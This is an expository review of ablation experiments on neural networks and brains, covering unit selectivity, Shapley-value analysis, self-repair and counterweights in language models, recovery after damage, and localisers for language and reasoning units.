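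Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, extended the argument to small groups of units in VGG-16, a larger network trained on the same 365 kinds of place. They first labelled each unit by comparing the parts of the images where its activation was in its top 1% with the parts that showed a given concept, such as a tree. The match is the overlap divided by the total area covered by either. If a unit's top activations cover 100 pixels, trees cover 300 and 60 belong to both, the match is 60/340, or 0.18. Counting any match of at least 0.04, they found units for 51 kinds of object in the last convolutional layer, although the training data had labels only for places.

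Bau and colleagues removed individual units from a network trained to recognise 365 classes of place. The four units that mattered most for ski resorts detected snow, mountains, trees and houses. Removing them lowered the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other places from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, where guessing would give 50%, but accuracy over all classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When they instead kept those 20 and removed the other 492 units in the layer, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%. The other classes followed the same pattern on average. They ranked the units on training images and measured the damage on different ones, so the result does not come from picking units that happened to matter for the test images.

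This is good evidence that recognising a class depends on a small part of a layer, but classes share units. If each of 365 classes relies on 20 out of 512 units, the average unit serves about 14 classes. The units with the clearest labels were also the ones that mattered to many classes. A snow detector may help to recognise every kind of snowy place, so it has low *class* selectivity even if it responds only to snow. Much of the dispute comes from the difference between selectivity for classes and selectivity for features, and Morcos and colleagues had noted that they measured only the first.

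*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that few units reach even the low threshold of 0.04, and that removing units lowers performance on a class by only about 8% on average, with 50% as an extreme case. It predicts that a network would barely get worse at detecting aeroplanes if it lost all 37 of its aeroplane units. The ski resort experiment doesn't settle this, because Bau and colleagues chose those units by the damage their removal caused and not by their labels. In a more relevant experiment, on a network that generates pictures, they found that removing 20 tree units erased more than half of the tree area from pictures of churches and left other objects intact.

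Studies of other kinds of network also suggest that selective units matter for particular tasks. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) switched off 28 units in a language model, about 0.006% of the total. When these were the units whose influence differed most between sentences from a common-sense test and random text, performance fell by 17.8%. Switching off 28 random units, or the 28 with the greatest average influence, made almost no difference. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that removing 26 units specific to classical music and jazz from an audio model affected classification more than removing random units.

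Some units are necessary for everything a network does. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports small sets of such units in all 21 language models it examined. Removing three units from a model with over a billion of them reduced its scores to zero on seven tests, ranging from mathematics to factual questions. The model failed every test because it could no longer produce sensible text, so the result doesn't show that those three units contained all of its mathematics and facts. Part of the collapse may also be spoofing, since Qin and colleagues set the units to zero. They got the same results at higher numerical precision, which rules out rounding errors but not spoofing.

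Removing one unit at a time would not have revealed these units. In one of the smaller models, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 17.9 before any damage. Removing any one of four critical units raised it to at most 18.5, while removing all four raised it to about 1.6 million.

### Whether networks need selective units

Ablation shows what a finished network relies on, but not whether it had to develop in that way. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training. Training normally minimises the classification error. They made it minimise

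classification error − α × average selectivity,

so that a negative α discourages selective units and a positive α encourages them. Without the extra term, an 18-layer network trained on small photographs from 200 classes had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.57%. Reducing selectivity to 0.22 raised accuracy to 53.60%. At 0.12, accuracy was about the same as in the ordinary network, and it fell when they reduced selectivity much further. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting, and at a strong one to about 25%.

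The network might have shifted its selectivity to combinations of units, which the penalty did not cover. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective weighted combination they could find, and its selectivity also fell, except in the last two convolutional layers. So these networks needed far less class selectivity than they normally develop.

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, found that the effect of removing class-selective units changes during training. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the data, then fell over the next few passes in the early and middle layers. Removing selective units from these layers did the most damage near the start of training, but at every stage it did less damage than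 removing random units. In the last group of layers, selectivity stayed high and selective units remained more important than random ones.

Ranadive and colleagues found that suppressing selectivity from the start of training made the network significantly less accurate, but suppressing it from the fifth pass onwards made little difference. They see the selective units that remain in the early and middle layers as leftovers from a crude solution that the network learned early and later replaced. The harm from early suppression conflicts with the improvement that Leavitt and Morcos reported. The reason is unclear because the two studies used different networks and images. In both, however, the trained networks could do without much of the selectivity in their earlier layers. Unless a unit is close to the output, its response to a single class is therefore weak evidence that the network uses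 it to recognise that class.

### Why one unit responds to several things

Some units respond to several classes because the classes share a part. When Zhou and colleagues removed a unit that responded to wheels, accuracy fell most for classes in which wheels are important. Other units, called polysemantic, respond to things that have nothing obvious in common. A common explanation is that a network has more features to represent than it has units, but only a few of those features are present in any one input.

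Suppose a layer has four units and represents each feature by activating two of them. The six possible pairs can represent six features, and each unit takes part in three of them. If only one feature is present, the active pair identifies it. If the features {1, 2} and {3, 4} occur together, all four units are active, just as they are when {1, 3} and {2, 4} occur together. The scheme therefore works only if features rarely coincide. Removing unit 1 weakens three unrelated features without fully erasing any of them. An ablation map would list all three beside unit 1, although each also depends on a second unit.

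Neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in planning and decisions, also respond to combinations of task features (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013, *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*). This property is called mixed selectivity. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* distinguishes pure selectivity, where a neuron responds to one feature, from linear and nonlinear mixtures of features.

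Neurons that mix features nonlinearly make new tasks possible. Let a and b each be 1 if a particular feature is present and 0 if it is absent, and suppose a later neuron should fire when exactly one of the two features is present. A weighted sum of a and b with a fixed threshold can't do this, because if each feature alone passes the threshold, both together pass it too. If another neuron computes the product a × b, the later neuron can use the sum a + b − 2ab, which equals 1 when exactly one feature is present and 0 otherwise. Nonlinear mixing therefore lets later neurons read out many different combinations of features with weighted sums.

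Cortex also contains selective neurons. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* found some prefrontal neurons that responded only to a number, some that responded only to a decision, and others that responded to both. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* describes a continuous range of neurons, from highly selective to thoroughly mixed. Artificial networks can develop similar mixtures. In *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation*, a network learned to judge either the colour or the motion of a stimulus depending on a cue, and about 22% of its units responded to both the cue and the stimulus.

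This resemblance is real, but mixed responses can arise for different reasons. In the four-unit example, features share units to save space, which causes confusion when the features occur together. In the prefrontal cortex, mixing may be useful in itself. *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes* describes it as a way to represent several variables with little interference. Removing a single unit cannot show which reason applies, because removing either kind of unit affects several things.

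### Learned features in place of units

If a network represents a feature as a pattern across several units, the experimenter can try to remove the pattern and leave the units in place. The usual tool for finding such patterns is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first. It turns a layer's activations x into a longer list of feature values,

f = g(W(x − b) + c),

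where W, b and c are learned numbers and g is a simple function. It then rebuilds x from f. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and keeps most entries of f at zero. In the four-unit example, a successful autoencoder would have six entries, one for each pair. Setting one entry to zero before rebuilding the activations would remove that feature and leave the other five alone.

Several teams adopted learned features as their basic elements in 2025, but the method has weaknesses. Arora, Wu and colleagues explain in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that the activations rebuilt from these features never exactly match the originals, which leaves an error that nobody can interpret. One concept can split into several features, or one feature can absorb part of another, so the learned features may be polysemantic too. Following a model through its training also takes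 extra computation.

Arora and colleagues asked whether learned features are needed at all. They tested a language model with eight billion weights, Llama 3.1 8B, on choosing verbs that agree with their subjects, such as "are" after "The parents". The score m was the model's preference for the correct verb form over the wrong one. They ranked the units by their estimated effect on m, selected the highest as a circuit, and set units outside it to their mean activations. They judged each circuit by two numbers:

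faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m₀) / (m of the full model − m₀)

completeness = (m with only the circuit ablated − m₀) / (m of the full model − m₀)

Here m₀ is the score when everything is ablated. If the full model scores 4, the circuit alone scores 3.8, the model without the circuit scores 0.2, and m₀ is 0, then faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Bau and colleagues had already run the same two tests on the 20 units for ski resorts, first removing them and then keeping only them.

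About 200 ordinary units came close to perfect on both measures, and circuits of learned features were no smaller for the same quality. Earlier comparisons favoured learned features partly because they examined the output of each feed-forward block, after its last set of weights had mixed the units together. Using the units' own activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A network's activation function acts on each unit separately, which makes features more likely to line up with units. This would also explain why Zhou and colleagues found real units more specialised than random directions.

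Subject–verb agreement in short, regular sentences is an easy case, and the result does not show that every unit has a clear meaning. Arora and colleagues also tested two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small groups of units represented the state, and changing their activations changed the model's answer.

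## Redundancy, recovery and the need to remove units together

Removing one unit at a time shows whether the rest of the network can perform the task without it. If accuracy stays the same, the unit may be idle, or another unit may be able to do the same work. Lillian and colleagues always left nine of their ten groups intact, so their robot experiment could not distinguish between these cases.

Suppose units A and B both detect vertical strokes, and a network recognises the digit 1 as long as either of them works. Let V(S) be the network's performance when only the units in S are intact, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Then V(A, B), V(A) and V(B) are all 1, and V(∅), with neither unit intact, is 0. Removing A alone lowers performance by V(A, B) − V(B) = 0, and removing B alone also lowers it by 0. Removing units one at a time would therefore make both seem unimportant, although the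 network fails when both are removed.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide a joint payoff fairly among the players of a game, avoids this problem. Start with every unit removed and restore them one at a time in some order. Credit each unit with the improvement that occurs when it returns, then average its credit over all possible orders:

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [V(P ∪ {i}) − V(P)], summed over all n! orders,

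where n is the number of units and P is the set of units restored before unit i. Two units have only two orders. If A returns first, it earns 1 and B earns 0, and if B returns first, the credits are reversed. Each unit therefore has a Shapley value of ½.

The value still does not reveal redundancy by itself. If the task needed both units, removing either would cause complete failure, but whichever unit returned second would earn the whole credit, and both would again average ½. The two cases differ in the interaction between the units,

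I = V(A, B) − V(A) − V(B) + V(∅),

which is −1 if either unit suffices and +1 if the task needs both.

### Removing pairs of units

*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* tested for redundancy in the small digit network by removing pairs of units from the 20 in its first hidden layer. Meyes and colleagues looked for pairs whose joint removal did more damage than the two single removals added together. Units 4 and 16 showed the largest excess. Units 12 and 19 were another example. The network read more than half of all 6s correctly with either one missing but misread those same 6s with both missing. Joint removal could also improve accuracy by more than the two single removals combined. Accuracy on 5s rose by 3.14 points without unit 5 and by 0.45 points without unit 10, but by 5.16 points without both.

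Meyes and colleagues concluded that the units store some features redundantly. This is a reasonable explanation, but accuracy can exaggerate the effect of removing units together even if they have nothing in common. Suppose the output for the correct digit leads the next highest by 1.0, and each of two units adds 0.6 to that lead. Removing either unit leaves a lead of 0.4, so the answer stays correct, but removing both puts the correct digit 0.2 behind. Accuracy then falls by more than the sum of the single effects, even though the effects on the outputs only add up. Measuring the outputs as well as the answers would distinguish this case from true redundancy.

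### Shapley analysis of networks and brains

Calculating exact Shapley values means testing every combination of intact units. A layer of 20 units has about a million combinations, and each additional unit doubles the number. Researchers therefore average the credits over a random sample of orders. Alon Keinan and colleagues developed this approach for lesion experiments in the early 2000s and called it multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis.

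Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, applied Shapley analysis to a small network that played the arcade game Space Invaders. The network scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for people. Removing a unit called neuron 0 made almost no difference, but the Shapley analysis, based on 1,000 random orders, ranked it as the most important unit. They also cut individual connections, and the most damaging cut was to the one that feeds neuron 0's output back to itself. Removing the whole neuron did less damage, even though it also removes this connection and ten others. Presumably neuron 0 sends misleading signals without its feedback connection, and removing the neuron stops them.

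Larger networks need further shortcuts. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, studied Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters (units that the network repeats across the image). They removed filters in random orders, stopped each run once accuracy had become negligible, and counted all later contributions as zero. They also tracked a range of plausible values for each filter and kept sampling only the filters whose range left it unclear whether they belonged in the top 100. Each shortcut reduced the work roughly tenfold. Removing the ten filters with the highest values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters had no effect.

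In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) analysed Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with eight alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, in each of its 32 layers. Sampling 1,000 orders of its 256 experts took almost nine days on one graphics processor. Removing the 70 experts that contributed least to arithmetic lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by only 14%, about as much as removing a single top expert. Dixit and colleagues suggest that some experts are redundant, but they ranked the experts by their contribution to arithmetic, so some of the 70 may serve other tasks.

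In their experiments with digit networks of 200 hidden units, removing the 40 most important units reduced accuracy to chance if training had penalised large weights, but only to 50% if it had not. The penalty made the networks rely on fewer units. How well a network withstands damage therefore depends partly on how it was trained, and not only on the fact that its knowledge is stored in weights.

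For brains, the regions are the players, and the regions that an injury spares form the intact set, as *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* explains. However, researchers cannot choose the injuries. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* applied the method to 272 patients and 150 brain regions and fibre tracts. These 150 parts have about 10⁴⁵ possible combinations, so the analysis had to estimate the effects of nearly all of them. It attributed movement problems mainly to a few pathways, including the tract from the cortex to the spinal cord. This makes anatomical sense, because many areas of cortex can help to plan a movement but their signals reach the muscles through few routes.

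### Immediate compensation in language models

Language models can compensate for a missing component while they are still processing the same input. This is called self-repair. The weights stay the same, but later layers produce different activations because their inputs have changed.

Researchers measure self-repair by comparing a component's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the component's own output adds to the score of the correct next word through the residual stream. The total effect is how much that score changes when the component is removed and the later layers can adjust. In an example from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024), if a component adds 0.5 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3.

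In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured how later layers compensate when an earlier one is disrupted. They used a model with seven billion weights and 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. For layers in the middle of the model, later layers restored about 70% of the score that the model's favoured word had lost. Part of the recovery came from another attention layer that contributed more than usual. The rest came from late feed-forward layers that normally lower the favoured word's score but now lowered it less.

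Other researchers had suspected that dropout causes self-repair, but McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be necessary for it.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models after removing single attention heads, the parallel components that make up an attention layer. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes the score of the correct word even rose after the removal. Part of the effect came from normalisation, a step that divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the model calculates its scores. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If the score is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the rescaling factor is 1.02, the change is

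0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31.

A rescaling of only 2% has offset more than a third of the loss, although no other component has taken over the head's function. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for roughly 30% of self-repair, but warn that this figure is imprecise.

Some components do take over when others are removed. The best-known case is GPT-2 small's ability to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with the right name. Three attention heads, called name movers, normally copy the name to the output, and eight others serve as backups. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three name movers. The correct name's lead over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held the backups at their normal outputs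 to prevent them from responding, the lead fell by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

Gong and colleagues also proved that measurements of individual components in an intact model can fail to distinguish a completely inactive backup from an irrelevant component. They therefore measure each candidate's effect twice, before and after removing the main components, and rank the candidates by the increase. In the example of units A and B, B's effect rises from 0 to 1 once A is gone, while an idle unit's effect stays at 0. This takes only two runs per candidate plus two shared ones, far fewer than a Shapley analysis. The method ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. But the experimenter must already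 know which main components to remove. The method was also much less precise outside this well-studied case. In twelve tests on four groups of heads, its rankings had an average correlation of only 0.12 with independent measurements of repair.

### Backups and counterweights

The word "backup" suggests a component that switches on when another fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most compensating components are already active in the intact model and work against the component they later seem to replace. They asked four language models whether short statements were true or false. In each model, one or two units carried more than half of the signal for the answer. Ahmad and colleagues varied this signal gradually. They set its strength, λ, to 1 for its normal value, −1 for its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 for the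 midpoint. They then measured how much each later component contributed to the correct answer, and fitted a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

Suppose a component has own = 1 and γ = −3. In the intact model, where λ = 1, it contributes −2, which counts against the correct answer. When the signal disappears and λ = 0, it contributes +1. The component follows the same rule in both cases, but an ordinary ablation would show a gain of 3, which looks like a repair. Ahmad and colleagues call such components counterweights.

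Of 81 components, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the components' contributions at two intermediate strengths with a median error of 9% of each component's range. A component that switched on only after a failure should stay constant at first and then rise, so this is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least on this one task. The proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere, because Ahmad and colleagues selected components that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood.

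They also tested the name-completion task, where seven of the ten heads they could examine followed the same rule, all as counterweights. This is compatible with Gong and colleagues' results. The backups already contributed 0.57 before the name movers were removed, so as a group they were active. A head can help in the intact model and help more when the name movers' signal weakens.

If self-repair usually comes from releasing an existing opposition, it need not have developed to protect against damage. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training may occasionally break components, which would favour networks that can cope, but Rushing and Nanda suspect that much of self-repair is a by-product. Some other kinds of robustness also arise without training for them. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small transformers only on intact number sequences, yet the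 models could correctly continue some sequences that had been partly corrupted.

### Relearning after damage

Immediate compensation uses a network's existing weights, while relearning changes them. Meyes and colleagues studied relearning in VGG-19, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They chose the two convolutional layers where damage did the most harm, removed a quarter of the filters in one of them, and resumed training. They kept the layers before the damage fixed, so the recovery had to come from the rest of the network. After one pass through the training images, top-five accuracy (how often the right class was among the network's top five guesses) returned to within one point of its original level, even when the initial losses differed by up to 30 points.

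They then repeated the procedure, each time choosing a random quarter of the layer's filters to remove, some of which were already gone, and retraining the network until it stopped improving. When about 80% of the filters in either layer were missing, accuracy was still less than four points below the original. Reaching that level would have taken five or six rounds, with at least five passes through the data after each, so the result does not show that the network could have lost 80% at once.

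The speed of the recovery suggests that most of the knowledge had survived in the other layers and the network mainly had to adjust to a different input. But one pass supplies more than a million correct answers, so the experiment cannot distinguish surviving knowledge from relearned knowledge. Training an identical network with new random weights in the layers after the damaged one would show how much a network can learn from a single pass without the surviving knowledge.

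### Recovery in brains

Biologists distinguish redundancy from degeneracy, in which parts that differ in structure and normal function can produce the same result. For example, a person can judge distance by comparing the views from the two eyes or from the apparent size of familiar objects, and losing one eye leaves the second method intact. The name-mover backups look more like redundancy. Rushing and Nanda report that these heads also copy names in other kinds of text, and start doing so in the original task if they receive the name movers' input. Counterweights are closer to degeneracy, because they normally do something different from the component whose loss they offset.

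After a stroke, several processes contribute to recovery at different times. Surviving circuits respond at once through their existing connections. Over the following days and weeks, swelling goes down and distant regions that had stopped working may recover. Over weeks and months, practice strengthens some connections, and neurons form new ones. This capacity to change connections is called plasticity.

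| Process | Artificial network | Brain | Resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity | Several units can support the same answer | Redundancy and degeneracy | Partly in organisation |
| Immediate compensation | Later layers respond with unchanged weights | Surviving circuits respond through existing connections | Possibly in mechanism |
| Relearning | Backpropagation, usually with many labelled examples | Practice, plasticity and new connections | Only in outcome |
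| Healing | None | Less swelling, recovery of distant regions | None |

The closest resemblance in mechanism involves opposing influences. Fakhar and Hilgetag describe the Sprague effect, in which a second brain lesion partly or completely restores an ability that a first lesion disrupted. In the original experiments, cats that had lost visual cortex on one side responded again to objects in the affected half of their visual field after damage to a midbrain structure on the other side. The usual explanation is that the second lesion removed an inhibiting influence. In their game-playing network, Fakhar and Hilgetag also found a few pairs of units where removing one restored performance that the loss of the other had disrupted. Counterweights in language models likewise show that losing a signal can release an opposing one. These findings make a shared principle plausible, but nobody has shown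 that the same kind of circuit is responsible in brains and networks.

Relearning in networks and brains is similar only in its result. VGG-19 relearned from its entire original training set, with correct labels. A stroke patient practises with far fewer examples and less exact feedback, while the brain is physically changing. Some children who have lost half of their brain develop almost normally, but this is also a poor match for self-repair because it takes years of learning and growth. A closer comparison would use patients examined within hours of the injury, before they have relearned much, or networks retrained on few examples.

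## Whether language models separate language from reasoning as brains do

The human brain seems to keep language and reasoning largely separate, but a language model's design does not assign them to different parts. If trained models had developed the same division, it would be a much more specific resemblance to the brain than resistance to damage, which many kinds of network show.

### Four networks in the human brain

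The language network lies mainly in the frontal and temporal lobes of the left hemisphere. It responds more strongly to sentences than to lists of made-up words, whether people hear or read them. It responds about equally to grammar and word meaning, and far less to arithmetic or music. People with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, can often still calculate and reason.

The multiple-demand network, in the frontal and parietal lobes of both hemispheres, becomes more active as a task gets harder, whatever the task. It supports attention and working memory, and people use it for mathematics, logic and reading computer code. The theory-of-mind network lies around the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes and along the midline of the brain. It becomes active when people think about what someone believes or wants. A fourth network supports intuitive physics, such as judging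 whether an object will float or fall.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, mention critics who think this account of the language network relies too heavily on brain scans. Others doubt that anyone can separate the form of language from its use.

Mahowald and colleagues used that separation to distinguish formal from functional competence in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023). Formal competence means getting the form of language right, including grammar, word endings and word choice. In people, it depends on the language network. Functional competence means using language to achieve something, which also takes reasoning, knowledge of the world and an understanding of other people. They argued that language models were much better at formal than functional competence, and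 that models might improve if they kept the two separate. Models have since become far better at reasoning, so researchers can now ask whether the separation developed along with that ability.

### Finding language units with a functional localiser

The position of a brain network differs from person to person, so neuroscientists find it in each individual with a functional localiser. They present two sets of stimuli that are as similar as possible, except that one engages the ability of interest more, and select the areas that respond more to that set. For language, they usually compare sentences with strings of non-words. The visual areas needed for reading respond to both, so the comparison leaves them out.

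AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the same method to language models. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, and recorded the residual stream after every block. They treated each number in the stream as a unit, a looser use of the word than usual, because each number is a running total of contributions from many artificial neurons. A Llama model with eight billion weights has 32 blocks and 4,096 numbers after each, for a total of 131,072 units.

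They ranked the units by Welch's t-statistic, which compares the difference between two averages with the uncertainty in that difference:

t = (ā₁ − ā₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here ā₁ and ā₂ are the unit's average activations on sentences and non-words, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of stimuli. Suppose a unit averages 2.0 on sentences and 1.4 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 1.5 for both. With 240 stimuli in each set, the denominator is about 0.14 and t is about 4.4, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

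AlKhamissi and colleagues then set the highest-ranking units to zero. In ten models, removing just 0.125% of the units lowered scores on three sets of language tests by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for the same number of random units. Removing the top 1% destroyed the models' fluency. Intact models continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog", but one damaged model only repeated "fool". When the team removed random units instead, the continuation was almost unchanged.

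The strength of the selected units' responses to new stimuli also followed the same order as in the human language network. Ordinary sentences produced the strongest response and scrambled non-words the weakest, with scrambled real words and grammatical nonsense in between. The units responded less to equations and computer code than to sentences.

This is evidence that some units matter more than others for language, but it does not show that language is separate from reasoning. As AlKhamissi and colleagues point out, a model that has lost these units can no longer process its input, so it fails every task presented in words. A person with aphasia can show intact reasoning on a task without words, but these models could receive questions only in words.

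### Zeros and outliers

Hanna and colleagues doubt that AlKhamissi and colleagues found a language network. Because AlKhamissi and colleagues' study used zero ablation, the collapse may have been caused by spoofing (the harm done by the replacement value). The comparison with random units would rule this out only if the selected units were otherwise ordinary. In many language models, a few outlier units have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer. Storing these values with less precision can ruin a model's performance, and setting them to zero is a far bigger change.

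Removing a small random sample of units is a poor control for removing the outliers, because the sample will usually miss most of them. The repeated syllables also resemble the collapse Qin and colleagues caused by removing as few as three units, which harmed everything the model did.

However, a large activation does not by itself give a unit a high rank. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of t by 20, so t stays the same. An outlier is selected only if it also responds consistently more to sentences, but a few such units could cause the collapse.

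A later study of grammar used controls that address part of this objection. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2026; first posted December 2025) examined 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models, using 1,000 pairs of sentences for each phenomenon, one grammatical and one not. The researchers used half of the pairs to select the 1% of units that best distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. They then set these units to zero and tested on the other half whether the model still gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 points when they zeroed random units. Ablating the selected units also reduced accuracy more than ablating random ones when units were set to their mean activation, so the result does not depend on setting them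 to zero.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested whether the localiser was picking the same outlier units whatever the contrast. They took only grammatical sentences and labelled half of them "ungrammatical" at random. If the localiser was picking outliers, it would have selected largely the same units from both halves of this fake data. The two selections shared 1.03% of their units, about what chance would produce. For the real phenomena, the overlap was between 63% and 95%.

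The damage ranged from 20.91 points in one model to 0.76 in another. When the team removed 5% of the units, removing the selected ones did little more damage than removing random ones (15.17 points against 12.72). The localiser therefore finds units that matter for grammar in some models, but removing them does clearly more damage than removing random units only when the selection is small.

These units did not form a single system for grammar either. The main exception was agreement, as in "the keys are", "these keys" and "Katherine helps herself". Each kind of agreement shared 15–23% of its units with the other kinds, but only 6–8% with phenomena that do not involve agreement. Agreement units also overlapped across languages, especially those with similar grammar. But no unit was in the top 1% for all 67 phenomena, whereas the human language network responds to both grammar and word meaning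 throughout.

Even the agreement units may not be purely grammatical. Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs with others that changed the meaning but not the grammar, and identified the units that responded to the change. These overlapped with the agreement units by 13%, not far below the overlap between the units for some kinds of agreement.

### Localisers for reasoning

AlKhamissi and colleagues also looked for counterparts of the multiple-demand and theory-of-mind networks. For the multiple-demand network, they compared hard sums using numbers between 100 and 200 with easy sums using numbers up to 20. For the theory-of-mind network, they compared ten stories about someone's false belief with ten about an outdated photograph or record. Both kinds of story involve a mistaken picture of the world, but only the false-belief stories require thinking about someone's mind.

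If a model has a multiple-demand network, removing it should reduce performance more on harder mathematics questions. AlKhamissi and colleagues found this pattern in three of ten models. Removing the theory-of-mind units had a specific effect in four of the ten.

Ten stories per set may be too few to rank so many units. The unit in the earlier example had a t of 4.4 with 240 stimuli in each set. With ten, the same averages and standard deviations give a t of 0.9. Even if no unit in the model distinguished the two kinds of story, about 1% of units would score above 2.6 by chance, and the localiser would select those over a unit like the one in the example. Arithmetic had 100 problems in each set, so a small sample does not explain its mixed results. But hard and easy sums also differ in the length of their numbers, so some of the selected units may respond to long numbers rather than to difficulty.

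Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test of the method in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, using 11 language models and five models that also accept images, with 3 to 90 billion weights. They compared the effect of removing the top 1% of units with the effects of removing the bottom 1% and 15 random selections. On three theory-of-mind tests and three tests of mathematics and visual reasoning, removing the top units did not harm performance significantly more than removing the controls. On one mathematics test, removing the bottom units harmed performance the most. Removing the units selected with arithmetic also harmed performance on the theory-of-mind tests more than removing those selected with false-belief stories.

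The damage from the bottom units is less surprising given how they were chosen. Jamaa and colleagues treat them as the units least involved in the task, but they picked the units with the lowest t, which are those with consistently higher activations on the control stimuli. A unit that is more active on easy sums than on hard ones distinguishes between them just as well as a unit that does the reverse, so the bottom units were a poor control. The random units were a fair control, and the top units failed the comparison with them too.

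### Circuits and attribution patching

A localiser selects units by how differently they respond to two kinds of input, whether or not they affect the model's answer, while circuit analysis selects components, and sometimes the connections between them, by their effect on the answer. The resulting circuit should be able to perform the task on its own.

The search begins with pairs of inputs that have different correct continuations, such as "The keys on the table" and "The key on the table". A score m measures the model's preference for "are" over "is". In activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on the first input but gives one component the activation it had on the second. The resulting fall in m measures that component's effect. This is resample ablation with a matched replacement, and it keeps each activation within its normal range.

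Testing every component separately would take millions of runs in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together:

effect of unit i ≈ (zᵢ − zᵢ′) × ∂m/∂zᵢ

The first factor is the difference between the unit's activations on the original input (zᵢ) and on the alternative (zᵢ′). The second is the gradient, the rate at which m changes with the unit's activation. Backpropagation calculates the gradients for all units in one backward pass, so each pair of inputs needs only two forward passes and one backward pass.

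Suppose a unit has an activation of 3 after "keys" and 1 after "key", and the gradient is 0.2. Its estimated effect is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. If a unit distinguishes the two nouns perfectly but has no influence on the verb, its gradient is 0 and so is its estimated effect, although a localiser could still rank it first.

The estimate assumes that m changes at a constant rate. If m stops rising once the activation passes 2, the gradient at 3 is 0, so the formula misses a unit that matters. Hanna and colleagues reduced this problem by calculating gradients at several points between the two inputs.

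### Little overlap, but some transfer between circuits

Hanna and colleagues found circuits for ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion weights. Five tasks were formal, such as subject–verb agreement, the plurals of invented words, and completing "Roses are a type of". The other five were functional, such as naming a country's capital or tracking which box holds the apple. For each task, they ranked the connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks and kept the smallest set that restored at least 85% of the model's performance. On average, the circuits contained between 0.7% and 3% of all connections.

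They measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number in either. If the models had a single language network, formal circuits should overlap strongly with one another and hardly at all with functional ones. The median overlap was 0.15 between formal tasks, 0.11 between functional tasks, and 0.11 between a formal and a functional task. By comparison, naming a country's capital and naming the country from its capital, which are almost the same task, had an overlap of 0.43.

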